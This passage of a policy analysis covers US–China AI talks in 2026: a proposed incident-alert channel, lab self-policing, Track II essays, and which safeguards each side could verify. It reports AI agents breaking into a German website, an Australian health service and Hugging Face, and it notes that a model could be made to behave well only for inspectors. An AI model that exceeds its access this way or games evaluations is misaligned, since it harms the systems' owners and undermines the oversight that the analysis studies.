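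### New York and Washington, September 2026

The mood before the September talks was poor. Early that month Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). On 20 September Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan.

Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Greer said that controls on chips and chipmaking equipment were not part of the talks. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Chinese account listed AI among the subjects but did not address the American proposal.

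Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. This arrangement has an advantage over the Geneva talks because both governments want the trade talks to continue. But trade negotiators seldom know much about pathogens or hacking, and a trade dispute could now stop the AI talks as well. The current tariff truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

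Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and the two governments announced the dialogue and the incident channel on 25 and 26 September. The September wording below comes from *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both official texts.

| Meeting | American statements | Chinese statements |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May 2026 | Bessent: a protocol to keep models from non-state actors. White House list of results: nothing on AI | An "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI |
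| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a channel for "SI incidents" | An "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026", and a channel for "AI incidents" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Bessent: humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI | More coordination against AI safety risks, and AI always under human control |

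The two governments' September texts match far more closely than their May statements on North Korea did, which suggests that officials agreed on the wording line by line. The main difference is that the White House says the leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, while the Chinese text keeps "AI". Specialists normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, and under that definition the American text would leave out the models criminals use today. Nobody seems to intend this, but a written definition would remove the doubt.

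Both September texts describe the dialogue as an exchange of views on "risks and benefits". Neither passage mentions the non-state actors in Bessent's May announcement.

### How the incident channel would work

Few details of the channel are public. Bessent has said that either government should be able to alert the other swiftly to a serious incident involving its own models, but no more specific deadline is public. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements do not specify who will staff the channel, which incidents qualify or what should happen after a warning.

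The United States and the Soviet Union made a more precise agreement in 1971, promising to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. The country that owned the weapon also had to try to make it harmless. From 1988 both capitals had centres, staffed around the clock, for exchanging notices about nuclear arms.

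A serious AI incident is harder to define than a possible nuclear explosion. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website and turned it into a message board for other agents, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. In June, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during a training exercise, though OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patients' records. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. None of the three incidents had a known Chinese victim. Washington might have reported none of them if the channel covered only national security events. If it covered every break-in by an AI agent, Washington would have reported all three, and Beijing would have learned a good deal about weaknesses in OpenAI's security.

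A deadline is also hard to set. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the Hugging Face attack until a week after the attack ended, so a 24-hour limit would have to run from discovery. A government that wanted to hide something could then say it had only just found out.

The channel may also miss the warnings that matter most for joint denial. If a Chinese company catches a customer asking for help with a pathogen and closes the account, this may not count as an incident because no harm has occurred yet, even though the customer may go straight to an American company. And if criminals run a Chinese open-weight model on rented servers in Texas, Beijing will not know about it and so will have nothing to report.

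In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that without shared criteria either side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing body modelled partly on the two armed forces' talks about safety at sea. They think such arrangements last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get something useful. The maritime talks also show the limits of such arrangements, because China cancelled them, along with others, in August 2022 over Taiwan. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

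### Shenzhen and Miami

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), records Xi's call for coordination on AI safety but does not mention the incident channel.

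The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. Xinhua's account reports only Xi's less specific remark that AI must stay under human control. Bessent's own wording varied within one interview, from "any military decisions" to "major military actions", as AsiaOne quotes him. Neither version deals with terrorists. Bessent, who is Washington's chief negotiator on AI, also said in the interview that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, so he regards Chinese companies as part of the threat.

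It is unclear whether the AI exchange planned for November took place as a separate session. Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time that year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They could use the meeting to decide who responds on the channel and what must be reported, but tariffs and the expiring truce will also take up their time.

### Asking laboratories to police themselves

Before the September talks, American officials suggested that laboratories in both countries "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. The idea has some merit because the companies hold the account records and can act on a warning in minutes without a treaty. Rival banks have exchanged warnings about hackers for decades, because a gang that robs one bank will probably try others.

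Rival AI laboratories have less reason to trust one another. Three days after Reuters reported the idea, American security agencies accused four Chinese developers that would have to take part of distillation. American laboratories would also worry that their warnings would reach Chinese intelligence. When Anthropic caught hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state, warning a Chinese laboratory might have helped the hackers hide evidence.

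Self-policing also depends on companies reporting their own failures, and doing so can bring lawsuits and drive away customers. Outsiders could not tell an honest company with few incidents from one that left incidents unreported. Developers of open-weight models would have few account records to share.

The arrangement would work better if it started with criminals whom neither government protects, such as fraud gangs. Xi said in Shenzhen that joint work against telephone and online fraud had already produced results. AI companies could help by reporting the accounts and methods that fraudsters use.

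### The Brookings–Tsinghua essays

Chan's essay and the three replies come from a Track II dialogue that the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019. All four predate the 2026 talks, so events have already tested some of their ideas.

Chan proposes three measures. The first is a common set of safeguards, so that models in both countries refuse the same dangerous cyber, chemical and biological requests. The second is sharing information about people who try to misuse models, including examples of their requests and the models' responses. The third is a set of emergency hotlines, which the two sides would keep working through regular contact between emergencies. The governments have now agreed in outline to a hotline, which was the easiest of the three measures because it does not require any company to change a model.

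Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings thinks Chan's proposals make sense but doubts they are enough. He expects them to work only if the major powers act with shared purpose and stop using advanced technology against one another, and he urges China and Taiwan to find a form of coexistence that both can accept. Taiwan is a real obstacle, since China suspended talks over it in 2022 and 2024. But O'Hanlon's conditions are too demanding. Washington and Moscow negotiated the NPT during the Vietnam War, and AI safeguards might never come if they had to wait for a settlement over Taiwan.

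Qi Haotian, on the Chinese side, sets three conditions for cooperation:

- It should deal with specific dangers, such as intrusion into hospital networks or help with designing pathogens, and leave political values aside.
- It should grow in small steps, starting with each country adopting similar safeguards and with limited exchanges between technical experts.
- It should not hold back development, especially in poorer countries.

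Chan's safeguards fit the first two conditions well, but the third is harder to meet. Qi wants governments to build up regulators and technical protection instead of broadly limiting the spread of AI capabilities. Most developing countries would agree, but restrictions on open-weight models or chip sales would conflict with this condition. A filter on dangerous biology questions would satisfy it, because legitimate users in Kenya or Brazil would lose almost nothing.

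Zheng Lefeng argues that two countries cannot solve the problem alone, because attackers can turn to suppliers elsewhere. He says nuclear terrorism was held back by control of materials, states' duty to regulate people and firms on their territory, and a shared view that it was intolerable. He thinks material controls will not work for AI. He therefore wants Washington and Beijing to agree on a few "red lines", take them to regional and global forums, and use the United Nations to spell out what each state must do to prevent misuse.

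He is right that a bilateral deal will cover less as other countries learn to build capable models. For now, though, the two main suppliers can reach agreement more easily than 190 countries can. Poor compliance with Resolution 1540 is also a discouraging precedent for working through the UN. In any case, Trump said at the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

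### Negotiated limits or an exchange of practice?

American specialists disagree about what the official dialogue is for. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would put some constraints on Chinese AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. The analyst Paul Triolo favours red lines on matters such as AI-enabled hacking, stolen models and use by non-state actors. He expected little from the first meeting and told Reuters that the two sides would probably try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model (Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*). The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urges both governments to discuss the speed of AI development.

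MacCarthy and Schonander reject all this as premature. They want experts from both governments to meet often and compare how they test models and reduce risks, without either side making its actions depend on the other's. They call this approach "parallel", a term they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. They think red lines might come later, once the two sides have built some trust.

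The choice depends on how much of a burden a safeguard imposes and whether it works alone. Suppose a filter imposes a burden of 2 on a country, in the units of the first section's example, and reduces that country's expected harm by 5 whatever its rival does. The country will adopt the filter as soon as it learns how to build one, so an exchange of practice is enough. Holding back a powerful open-weight model is more like the assurance game, where each power restricts only if it trusts the other to do the same. Comparing test methods will not produce that trust, but a public commitment might if the other side could see a breach.

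MacCarthy and Schonander therefore have the better plan for hosted models, and McGuire and Triolo have the better case on releasing weights. MacCarthy and Schonander offer the Lima statement as a template, and it fits this division because each leader promised something he wanted to do anyway.

Both camps would keep chip controls out of the talks. McGuire thinks Washington could tighten them without ending cooperation on safety. The Shenzhen meeting partly supports his view, since it went ahead three days after Washington announced new chip restrictions. But Xi was hosting a summit of Pacific leaders that week, and cancelling the meeting would have been very damaging for him.

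### What each proposal would reveal

A proposal is easier to accept if it exposes few secrets and easier to trust if the other side can check it. The judgements below are rough.

| Proposal | What each side would reveal | What the other side could check |
|---|---|---|
| Common safeguards on hosted models | Which requests it fears most | Whether a model refuses, by sending it test questions |
| Information on people who misuse models | Customers' messages, and hints of how companies detect misuse | Whether a tip is true, sometimes, but not what was held back |
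| Incident channel | Accidents and attacks the public may not know about | Whether a warning came, if the incident later becomes known |
| Laboratories policing themselves | Companies' own failures | Almost nothing without outside auditors |
| Exchange of testing methods | Ways to draw out a model's full abilities | Whether the methods work, by trying them on open models |
| Limits on releasing weights | Test results for models near the limit | Any release, because it is public |
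| Limits on development | Training plans and unreleased models | Very little without inspectors in data centres |
| UN rules on states' duties | National laws and regulators | Whether a law exists, but rarely how well a state enforces it |

Common safeguards and limits on releases work best, because outsiders can check compliance by testing the product without entering a laboratory. As long as each government decides what to report through the incident channel, the channel reveals little and offers little assurance.

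For Chinese testers to examine hosted American models, Washington would have to allow them approved accounts, because the leading American companies do not offer their services in China. The companies would fear that the testers were collecting answers to train Chinese models. Limiting the testers to a few hundred questions would remove most of that risk, because that many would be enough to sample a model's refusals but far too few to copy its abilities. The accounts would also have to look ordinary, or a company could make its model behave well only for inspectors.
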